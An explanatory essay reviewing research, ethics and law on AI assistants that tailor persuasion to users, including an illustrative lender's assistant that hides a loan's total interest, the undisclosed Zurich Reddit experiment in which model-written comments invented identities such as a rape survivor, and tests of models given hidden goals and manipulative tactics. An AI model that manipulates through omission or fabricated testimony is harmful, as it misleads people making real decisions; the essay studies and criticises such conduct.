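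Carrillo and colleagues found that people's backgrounds, psychological traits and engagement accounted for about a third of the variation in how much they said their opinions had changed. People who enjoy effortful thinking, for example, tended to report larger changes. A campaign could use this information to predict who is easy to persuade and decide whom to approach, even if the information didn't help it choose an argument.

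#### The comparison group

The choice of comparison can make a small effect look large, as it did with the 81.2% figure, or suggest an effect where there may be none. Yazan and colleagues describe an example of the latter in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. In three experiments, all participants talked with an assistant that tailored its answers to their stated political preferences, and a later analysis picked out personalisation as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, the researchers added a group whose assistant did not personalise, and found no significant difference.

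The first three experiments could only compare conversations with more and less tailoring, and people who give an assistant more information to use in tailoring may also be more open to changing their minds.

The word "personalized" also causes confusion. Moore and colleagues report that GPT-5 persuaded a "personalized" group of 106 people, but they mean that participants chose the topic, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The result shows that an assistant can influence personal decisions, but not that tailored arguments work better than generic ones.

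#### What any conversation already tells the assistant

An assistant without a profile of the user can still adapt to what the user writes. Once Ruth had objected that the boat floats higher without the stone, the assistant knew which misunderstanding to address, and knowing her age and education would have added nothing. The "non-personalised" groups in these experiments therefore also received a good deal of tailoring. The experiments measure only what a profile adds to that tailoring, which may be much less than the total value of adapting to the user.

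Responding to what a user says could easily add more persuasion than having a profile of the user. Conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than a static message. If a seventh of that difference came from responding to what people said, it would equal the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured from personal information.

It might also help explain why Salvi and colleagues' central estimate is so much higher. Their debates had three short stages, and the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences in each, so it had little chance to learn about its opponent. A profile should help most when the conversation reveals little about the user. If so, profiles should help even more with static messages, but the results for those are mixed, so this can be only part of the explanation.

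Researchers could test the idea by giving some assistants the right profile, some a different participant's profile and some no profile. Each group would hold conversations of one, three or seven rounds. Assistants with the wrong profile would receive the same instructions to personalise as those with the right one, because Akbulut and colleagues' first-day result suggests that such instructions can have an effect of their own. If accurate information matters, assistants with the right profile should persuade users more than those with the wrong one, and the difference should shrink as conversations get longer and users reveal more about themselves.

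## Ethical objections to assistants that adapt their persuasion to each user

Giving assistants personal profiles of users has added little to their persuasiveness so far. But assistants that adapt only to what a user types are already persuasive, and most of the ethical objections apply to them too. Good doctors and teachers also adapt what they say to each person, so anyone who objects to assistants doing this has to explain what assistants do differently.

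### A vaccine and a loan

Nadia, a hypothetical user, is unsure whether to have her son vaccinated against measles. She has used the same clinic-run assistant for months, and it has recorded that she distrusts drug companies and worries about monthly bills. The assistant tells her about research that no drug company paid for, describes what measles can do to a child, and mentions that the vaccine can cause a fever.

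Suppose a lender runs the same system. Nadia needs £2,000 to repair her car and could borrow it from her credit union or from the lender.

| | Credit union | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest rate, charged monthly | 10% | 30% |
| Length of loan | 12 months | 36 months |
| Monthly payment | £176 | £85 |
| Total interest | about £110 | about £1,060 |

Because the user worries about monthly bills, the assistant tells her that the lender's loan costs £85 a month and the credit union's costs £176. It doesn't mention the total interest.

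The clinic's assistant and the lender's both make only true statements, tailor them to Nadia, and use a record she can't see, so none of these features can explain why the loan pitch seems worse. But the clinic probably shares her aim of keeping her son healthy, while the lender's aim differs from hers. The lender's assistant also leaves out a fact that would change her decision.

We can separate these two differences by changing one at a time. If the clinic's assistant hid the risk of fever from Nadia because it might put her off, its aim would still be good, but she could no longer weigh that risk. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes the general point that persuasion towards good ends, such as healthier behaviour, can still use manipulative means. If the lender's assistant instead gave both totals and admitted that it earns more from the more expensive loan, it would be selling to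 Nadia honestly. Whether the influence is manipulative therefore depends more on the omission than on the aim, though the aim greatly affects how much harm follows.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots, suggests that influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. The lender's assistant meets none of these conditions. Nadia can refuse the loan, but she doesn't have the information to do so sensibly. The clinic's assistant is harder to judge because it serves her goal of protecting her son, but perhaps not her wish to avoid companies she distrusts.

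A rough test of whether adapted persuasion is acceptable is whether it would still work if the assistant honestly explained why it chose that approach. A user who is told that the assistant is citing independent research because she distrusts drug companies might find the research more useful. But a sales pitch that quotes the monthly payment because the total would put the user off would fail if the assistant told him so.

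### Choosing arguments because they work

The objection from autonomy is about how an adaptive assistant selects its arguments:

1. To respect someone's autonomy, an adviser must try to change their mind with the considerations that matter most to the question.
2. An adaptive assistant uses whatever it predicts will move this particular person.
3. It therefore fails to respect their autonomy, even if everything it says is true.

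Premise 2 is literally true of the experimental systems that send whichever draft reply a second model rates most persuasive. The philosopher Michael Klenk, whose work *The Ethics of Generative AI* cites, supports premise 1. He treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness: the manipulator picks a method because it works and doesn't care whether it shows the other person their reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites on the harm to autonomy, instead define manipulation as hidden influence. Someone whose flattery is obvious may still be manipulating people on Klenk's account, but not on theirs.

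Defenders of adaptation can answer that all good teaching adapts to the student. The assistant told Ruth about the litres of displaced water because she had misunderstood displacement, and the argument that worked on her was also the most relevant one for her. Relevance depends partly on what a person already believes. Giving Nadia a leaflet that answers questions she never had is no more respectful than talking with her about her actual worries. Tailored conversations like these have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

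This is a good reply to the claim that adaptation is wrong in itself, but it doesn't help the lender, whose most effective argument isn't the most relevant one. A teacher wouldn't count it as success if pupils accepted a proof faster because she skipped the hard step. Unlike a pure persuader, she chooses only among sound explanations. A developer could imitate her by first discarding every reply that would make the user's beliefs less accurate, then sending the most effective of the rest. On questions such as immigration, though, people disagree about which beliefs are accurate.

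The comparison with teaching is also weaker over the long term, because teachers try to make themselves unnecessary, while a company that sells an assistant has little reason to help users do without it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* warns that routine reliance on persuasive systems may erode people's capacity for independent judgement. Short experiments can't test this prediction because it concerns effects over years.

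Definitions of manipulation are often broad enough to include ordinary teaching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Pupils rarely know why their teacher picked a particular example, so a strict reading would make most lessons manipulative. The report notes that researchers disagree about how to separate manipulation from legitimate influence.

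### Knowing the user while hiding the aim

People protect themselves from biased advice by discounting it. Nadia expects a car dealer to praise his cars, so she discounts his praise. But she has to know an adviser's aim to do this, and an adaptive assistant can have a detailed record of her while she knows nothing about its aim. She will then give its advice more weight than she would if she knew.

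Unequal knowledge is normal, however, and often useful. A doctor knows far more than a patient, including how patients tend to react to bad news. Patients accept this because the doctor has a duty to act in their interest and they can complain if she doesn't. The objection is strongest when an assistant has similar knowledge but no such duty. It is also stronger when the user can't tell what the assistant is trying to do. Nadia can guess the aim of a chatbot on the lender's website, but she can't guess that her everyday assistant is recommending the same loan because the lender pays a commission.

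In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), participants choosing between two options met AI-generated avatars of their own future selves. Showing only the future self who had taken one option effectively doubled the rate at which people shifted towards it. The researchers imagine a career-advice app that presents careers with certain employers more vividly because it has a partnership with them. Users would see a convincing older version of themselves with no sign of the partnership.

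A company might train an assistant only to increase sales, and the assistant might learn to leave out the total interest without anyone intending it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* asks whether words such as "manipulation" still apply when no human intended the influence. The answer affects whom we should blame, but it doesn't change the extra interest Nadia pays, which is about £950.

### Information given for another purpose

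Nadia mentioned her money worries to get help with a budget, and she probably didn't expect the assistant to use them to sell her a loan. Sharing information for one purpose doesn't mean agreeing to every other use of it, so the lender used hers without her consent.

But many people might consent to some personalisation. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) mentions possible benefits in healthcare and education. It suggests letting users decide how far an assistant adapts to their views and offering them a version that doesn't personalise. This would largely answer the objection for information that users knowingly provide, but it works less well for inferences. An assistant might guess someone's religion or ethnicity from how they write, and people can't meaningfully consent to a guess that they don't know is possible.

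The objection barely applies to an assistant that only responds to the user's last message, since every conversation requires that. It applies mainly to assistants that use a stored profile of the user. An honest persuader would probably lose little by giving up the profile.

### Trust and scale

Another worry is that adaptation makes an assistant seem more reliable than it is. If adaptation raises users' trust without making the advice more accurate, they will follow bad advice more often. The evidence that adaptation raises trust is mixed. In the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, personalisation at first made people less willing to accept advice. If an adaptive assistant does explain things better, some extra trust in it is deserved.

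The worry may be more serious for people who use an assistant for months. *Responsible Personalisation* describes a loop in which a system influences a user and then treats the user's reaction as new data about them, which reinforces its original assumptions. If Nadia takes the expensive loan, her record may list her as preferring low monthly payments, and the next offer will then look like a response to her tastes.

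The objection from scale is that one company can alter millions of private conversations overnight by changing a line of instructions. Journalists and rivals can see and answer a misleading television advert, but they don't see what an assistant tells each user.

There is also a statistical side to this. Suppose that 10,000 people each get advice from a different person, and that each adviser has a slant of about 5 points, as likely to lean one way as the other. The slants mostly cancel, and the average slant is typically only about

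5 / √10,000 = 0.05 points.

If one assistant with a slant of 5 points advises all 10,000 users, the average slant is 5 points because there are no opposing slants to offset it. The contrast with human advisers is smaller when they share a slant, as canvassers with the same script do. The example also assumes that one assistant dominates, whereas competing assistants with different slants would offset each other to some extent.

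Persuading people in private isn't unique to AI, because nobody records what a canvasser says on a doorstep. An operator usually has records of its assistant's conversations, so an outsider with access to them could check the assistant more thoroughly than anyone could check 10,000 canvassers. The objection that private persuasion escapes scrutiny is therefore strongest when only the operator can read the records.

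### The undisclosed experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested adaptive persuasion, without consent, on members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

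Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe the method. For each post, language models drafted sixteen replies, another model ranked them in a tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were generic, some came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, and some used a profile of the person who wrote the post. A separate model guessed that person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes this model's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

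According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers' draft paper reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, with success rates of 18% for personalised comments, 17% for generic ones and about 3% for human users. Dividing 137 by 1,783 gives 7.7%, but even the least successful of the three methods apparently reached about 9%, so the draft's rates must exclude many comments. If the rates are right, profiling people without their consent brought almost no advantage over generic comments.

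Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes planned instructions that forbade the models to lie about facts but allowed them to invent a persona and past experiences. He points out that the comparison with humans might therefore show only that debaters who can make up personal stories, whether human or AI, beat debaters who can't.

The models often used this permission. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, another to be a Black man with a low opinion of Black Lives Matter, and a third to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the 1,532 comments that Reddit let the moderators release. It labeled 43% as claiming a personal identity and 65% as appealing to personal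 experience. These labels can't show which comments changed anyone's mind. Still, someone who has worked at a shelter has seen things that others haven't, so her testimony is evidence. By inventing such testimony, the models gave people false evidence, and the instruction not to lie about facts did little to protect them.

#### The researchers' defence

The researchers argued that only an undisclosed test could measure the danger, because participants who consent know that someone may try to persuade them, while the targets of a malicious campaign don't. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that they also called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible compared with the forum's 7,000. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) quotes a note in which they added that people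 on the forum ask for opposing arguments and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm.

The ethics committee at the researchers' university had given them non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow all the forum's rules. The lead researcher later received a formal warning, although the university judged the risks minimal and the insights important. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were debating people. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), a statement by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, adds that the accounts wronged the marginalised groups they impersonated.

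People may well behave differently when they know about an experiment, as the Zurich researchers argued in their defence, but there are options between full disclosure and none. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained consent without telling participants whether their partner was human or AI. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, read beforehand that some information might be inaccurate, and received corrections before they left. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of posts from r/changemyview, the same forum the Zurich researchers used. None of these methods reproduces the situation of someone who suspects nothing, so the Zurich researchers were right that something would be missing.

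That missing knowledge can justify deception only if the experiment can provide it, and the invented life stories made this experiment's main comparison hard to interpret. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, but that informed consent underpins respect for persons. The argument that the accounts posted only 10 to 15 comments a day is even weaker, because their share of the forum would not matter to a rape survivor who confided in an account posing as another survivor.

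The Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a health law centre at Harvard, defended experiments without consent more generally in a post. It argued that testing two options on people without asking them can be more ethical than imposing one option on everyone because of a hunch. This is a strong argument for a company that has to choose some version of its product anyway. It doesn't fit the Zurich experiment, because forum members would have received no replies from these accounts if the researchers had done nothing.

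One commenter on Retraction Watch's article, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Sissela Bok, suggested that the researchers could have asked members in advance whether they would accept deceptive research of this general kind, without saying when it would happen. The moderators have said they would have refused. Respecting such a refusal might leave the question unanswered, which is a real drawback. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated but thought the researchers were well-meaning and right about the challenges of AI.

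According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers later apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The experiment therefore lost most of the benefit that was supposed to justify it.

### Influence outside experiments

The objections based on harm, especially the one from scale, depend on how much assistants influence people in ordinary life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, doubts that assistants will make as much difference as some people claim. He accepts that AI can persuade people in experiments, where researchers pay participants to talk to it. He argues that outside experiments, it is hard to get people's attention and to change views they have already formed.

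Simon cites a cost estimate by Chen and colleagues that fits his argument. They estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with language models and $100 with traditional campaigning. A budget of $1 million would then persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is useful but small, given that the software can produce arguments at almost no cost.

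Attention is less of an obstacle for an assistant that people already use. Nadia opened the conversation herself, so the lender didn't need an advert to get her attention. The Reddit experiment doesn't show that attention is a small obstacle, because the people who posted there had asked strangers to persuade them.

Some evidence suggests that settled views resist repeated conversations. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians talk with the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. Participants' conviction in their initial stance tended to persist. However, in the first three rounds the website offered them ready-made challenges to the assistant, such as asking whether it was sure. People who get no such prompts, and whose assistant tries harder to persuade them, may be easier to sway.

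Simon says these obstacles limit AI's helpful influence as well as its harmful influence. Anyone who cites them to play down the danger should therefore also expect less from assistants that correct false beliefs or help people quit smoking.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

The objection from scale and the worry about misplaced trust both rest on predictions about what happens to users, so both would be much weaker if researchers discovered that adaptive assistants have no effect on anyone's beliefs outside experiments. Nadia could still complain that the lender's assistant tried to mislead her, and the Reddit users could still complain that someone had experimented on them without asking.

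Suppose that adapting persuasion to each user had large effects and always moved people towards the truth. Someone who cares only about outcomes would have no objection left, but someone who thinks people have a right to know who is influencing them, and how, would still object. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the assistant acted wrongly, because their dispute is moral.

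The objection from autonomy depends on whether advisers must appeal to the most relevant reasons, which is a moral question, and on how often the most persuasive argument differs from the most relevant one, which is an empirical question. To study the second, researchers could have experts rate the relevance of each draft reply without seeing its persuasiveness score, then count how often the assistant chose a reply that ranked low. They could also tell users afterwards how the assistant had chosen its arguments and ask again how strongly they hold the belief. A large drop would suggest that the influence had depended on hiding the method, but a small drop would be harder to interpret because people sometimes keep a belief after learning that it came from a bad source.

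## Laws, company policies and whether the remedies work

The lender's assistant misled Nadia without telling her anything false. Whether it broke the law depends on where she lives and, in the European Union, on how much harm it did.

### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It bans an AI system that meets three conditions at once:

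1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
3. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A court could well call it deceptive to leave out the total interest. The lender might reply that it only trained the assistant to increase sales and never asked for the omission. That probably wouldn't help, because the ban covers systems that distort behaviour even if that wasn't their objective. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban doesn't require intent to manipulate.

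The second condition depends on what Nadia would otherwise have done. Nobody can observe that for one person, but an experiment could estimate it for many. Suppose the lender showed a random half of its customers the total interest on both loans, and showed the rest only the monthly payments. If 20% of the first group and 50% of the second took its loan, leaving out the total interest would have led 30 more in every 100 customers to borrow from the lender. A relevant argument might change as many decisions, but it would leave people better able to decide. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) accordingly put lawful persuasion outside the ban.

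The third condition is the hardest to meet. Nadia loses about £950, which may be significant for someone with money worries but trivial for someone else. If 10,000 customers each lose that much, the total is £9.5 million. The Act mentions harm to groups, but it doesn't settle whether many modest losses together count as significant. The guidelines can't settle this either, because they have no legal force. Foo quoted a Commission official saying so in a Reuters report when the guidelines came out, and wrote that they bar websites from using AI to trick people into spending money.

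Because of the harm condition, the ban also misses manipulation that does no significant harm, even though some people object to manipulation in itself. If the clinic's assistant hid the risk of fever to get Nadia's son vaccinated, it would have manipulated her, but the ban would not apply because the vaccine would probably do him good. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call the wrong of being manipulated process harm and the damage that results outcome harm. The ban requires both, so it would not cover most of the belief changes in this field's experiments, where it is hard to identify a significant harm from someone's view of a policy moving by 10 points.

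In most cases, it is therefore legal for an assistant to adapt its arguments or to pick the draft reply predicted to persuade the user most. The lender would probably break ordinary consumer law sooner, because EU rules on unfair commercial practices already forbid traders to leave out information customers need to make an informed decision.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context.

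### Companion chatbots in California, New York and China

Other governments have written rules for chatbots that offer company or emotional support.

| | Notice that the chatbot is not human | Break reminder | Ban on emotional manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | When a reasonable person could be misled, and always for known minors | Every three hours, for known minors | No |
| New York | At the start, at most once a day, and then every three hours | No | No |
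| China | For every user | After two hours, at any age | Yes |

California's legislators considered a stricter law than they passed. The July 2025 version of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) would have required reminders for all users and made companies take reasonable steps against engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The final version doesn't require those steps, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes the law's three-hour break reminder as being for users the company knows are minors. The law also exempts chatbots that companies use only for customer service, such as one on a lender's website.

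New York's notice, which appears every three hours, goes to adults too, but it only has to tell users that they are not communicating with a human and doesn't have to suggest a break (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but users cannot sue under this law themselves.

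China's rules go much further. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), five government bodies published them in April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. Just Security reports that Article 8 forbids providers from emotionally manipulating users towards decisions against their own interests. It also forbids catering to users so much that they become dependent or their real relationships suffer. Flattery alone would therefore not break the rule, because someone would have to link it to dependence or damaged relationships.

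Article 19 of the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) requires a convenient way to leave. An AI companion that begs users to stay when they say goodbye seems to violate the spirit of that article, but it might comply with the wording if it has a working exit button. The rules cover human-like interaction services, so they may not apply to an assistant that answers questions in a neutral tone.

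An assistant can change someone's mind in a conversation too short to reach any of these time limits. In the persuasion experiments, the British political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, while California and New York require a reminder only after three hours.

### What AI companies track and test

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks in new models, and left the problem to its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September, adding harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set no threshold for persuasion in its 2025 versions. The companies revise these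 documents often, so later versions may differ.

A threshold is useful only if there is a way to test whether a model has crossed it. Akbulut, Elasmar and their colleagues describe how Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with the model for at least five rounds, and rated a belief before and after. Some versions of the model were instructed to use particular manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. Others had the hidden goal but were not instructed to use those tactics, and were told not to deceive. Participants also chose whether to act on their final belief, including with money.

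The control group flipped through information cards that favoured one side. The cards could persuade people too, so this is a demanding comparison that measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information.

The researchers scored how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. The model could manipulate when told to, and it did change beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used these tactics didn't consistently predict its success. A company that only counts suspicious sentences in transcripts could therefore miss a model that influences people strongly, or flag one that barely influences them. Results also varied between topics and countries, so a model that passes a test in one setting may fail in another.

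Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the second score counts every change in belief, including changes that came from good reasons. An ethical experiment also cannot inflict significant harm on its participants, so a test like this cannot directly establish the kind of harm that the EU ban requires.

### Telling people that they face an AI

Most people who use a chatbot already know that it is one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a notice of the kind Article 50 requires, in the week before the article took effect. A chatbot argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign in conversations with 1,500 British adults. Some saw no label, and others saw a card and then a permanent banner based on the EU's own design. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 with it. The results rule out a label effect of more than about 3.7 points in either direction.

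Nearly everyone who was shown the label remembered it, which suggests they had noticed it. However, 29.5% of those shown no label falsely remembered one, and 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

Labels seem to make little difference even where the source is less obvious. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy that was labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. The messages shifted their views by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw one believed it. Rogiers and colleagues reviewed older experiments and found mixed results. In some, people found the same argument less persuasive when they thought an AI had written it.

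#### Two studies of conspiracy beliefs

Researchers can also test the value of disclosure by hiding the AI's identity. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* presented the same model as either an AI tool or an "expert", and the label made no significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points and belief in other unsupported claims by 5.

The researchers never told participants outright that the expert was human. Of those told their partner was an expert, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert group. To check whether this affected the result, the researchers assumed that dropouts had not changed their minds at all, and still found no difference.

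Ballot and colleagues used a similar design for beliefs about COVID-19 and got a different result. Belief fell by about 7 points when people thought their partner was an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. People also saw the supposed human as more neutral. On these figures, honestly labelling the AI would nearly halve the effect, so in this case fewer people would give up a false belief.

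But the researchers left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and people who doubt their partner may also be harder to persuade. Judging by the reported statistics, about 182 people remained in that group. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the group's average fall would have been

(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 269 ≈ 8.7 points,

which is much closer to the 7 points under the AI label. Zero is an extreme assumption, and excluding suspicious participants made no difference in the earlier study. Still, the exclusion makes the larger effect less certain. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may care more about the source when their health is at stake, or that they may have grown warier of chatbots since the earlier study.

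### Warning people about the aim

Telling people a chatbot's goal has reduced its influence more than telling them only that it is an AI. A third group in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points. They argued back more and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder, but they were not significantly angrier. Because the warning revealed the aim, the method and the concealment together, we can't tell which mattered. People might well resist a chatbot less if it had an aim but no orders to hide it.

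A more general warning may be enough to make AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. Two experiments with 3,208 Americans covered housing policy and 15 other political questions. The warnings reduced attitude change by 48%. Also telling participants which side the assistant would take made no significant difference, and their trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

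The 48% is less secure than its narrow confidence interval of 37% to 60% suggests. In a separate analysis, the warning reduced the change by 2.06 points, while the change without a warning averaged 8.42. Dividing one by the other gives only

2.06 / 8.42 ≈ 24%.

The calculations weight topics differently, so their results need not agree, and the 8.42 figure is very uncertain. Both analyses found that the warning worked, but "about half" is a rough estimate. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

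#### Where warnings did less

In one version of the experiments in *Just the Facts*, the researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Belief in the theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more, but the researchers still estimated a probability of at least 97% that the AI kept at least half its effect.

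Warnings also did little for shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a catalogue. They had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot promoted them. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered the chatbot figure to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant fall. Even with the labels, many people could not say afterwards which books the chatbot had promoted.

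When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but people were less likely to notice its aim. A seller who wants to avoid complaints might accept the lower persuasion rate.

The table shows each warning's effect as a share of the persuasion it was meant to reduce. For the shoppers, I count as persuasion only the choices above the 20% expected by chance.

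| Study | What the warning revealed | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Aim, method and order to conceal | 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | Models can be prompted to persuade | 48% |
| *Just the Facts* | The AI will try to change your mind | 17%, not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | Some books are sponsored, and which ones | 14%, not significant |

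One explanation is that people resist more when they believe the other side has equally good arguments, as is often true in politics. Someone who hears strong evidence against a conspiracy theory may not care why the AI offered it, and shoppers may not care why it promoted a book if the book looks good. The warnings also differed in wording and detail, so this remains a guess until someone tests the same warning on all three kinds of topic.

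#### Warnings against accurate assistants

A warning that makes people resist all persuasion also protects their false beliefs. Suppose a user has ten conversations with persuasive assistants. Eight move her 10 points towards the truth and two move her 10 points away from it, for a net gain of 60 points. A warning that halved every effect would prevent 10 points of error but also 40 points of improvement, reducing her net gain to 30. If only two of the ten assistants were accurate, she would have a net loss of 60 points, and the same warning would reduce it to 30.

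*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* shows that warning users about a model's bias can also make it less effective at correcting misconceptions. In the study, ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers warned some of the 2,144 participants that the model was biased against their party. The strongest warning included a picture of OpenAI's head beside a politician from the other party, and it made the corrections 28% less effective. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, the share who gave it up completely fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who saw this warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more, and afterwards they trusted AI less.

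Anyone can issue such a warning, including a politician who dislikes what an accurate assistant tells voters. To find out whether a warning makes people more discerning, researchers would have to give it to some users of an accurate assistant and some users of a misleading one, then check whether it reduces the misleading assistant's influence more. Orchinik and Rand call for such studies.

Disclosing an assistant's aim also works only if whoever runs it is honest about that aim. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* therefore argues for binding disclosures that outsiders can audit. It suggests modeling them on the EU's political advertising rules, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted the recipient. Those rules don't cover chatbots. Developers can also try to change the assistant's behavior instead of the user's. For example, instructing an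 assistant to argue accurately weakened its promotion of conspiracy theories much more than its debunking of them.

### Break reminders and later corrections

There appears to be no published experiment on whether the break reminders in these laws shorten conversations, reduce dependence or change what anyone believes. The evidence on AI labels gives some reason to doubt that reminding users the assistant is not human has much effect, because most of them already know it. Suggesting a break may be more useful, since people can lose track of time. Both parts of the reminder may become less effective with repetition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, cites research on how people's brains get used to security warnings.

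A companion app could test reminders fairly easily by randomly assigning its adult users to receive a reminder after one, two or three hours, or no reminder at all. It should record how long people stay and how they feel a month later. An app might also send a reminder and then have its chatbot ask the user to stay. Testing the two together would show whether the reminder still has an effect when the chatbot does this.

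Corrections made after users have been persuaded have had mixed results. A second conversation undid the conspiracy beliefs that an assistant had just created, but Salvi and colleagues found a much weaker effect on choices. After picking a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept it. When they then learned which books were sponsored and what the chatbot had been doing, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or around one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was the same for people who had seen the warning and labels from the start.

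Most people may have stood by their choice because the book was fine. Sponsorship was random, so promoted books were no worse on average than others, and a correction gave people little reason to switch. Nadia would have a much better reason to give up her loan if she learned the total interest, but someone would have to tell her while she could still cancel. In both experiments, researchers who knew exactly what the assistant had done gave the correction soon after the persuasion. An ordinary user may repeat the claim to friends or sign a contract before anyone finds the error, and the company that holds the transcript may have no duty to tell them.
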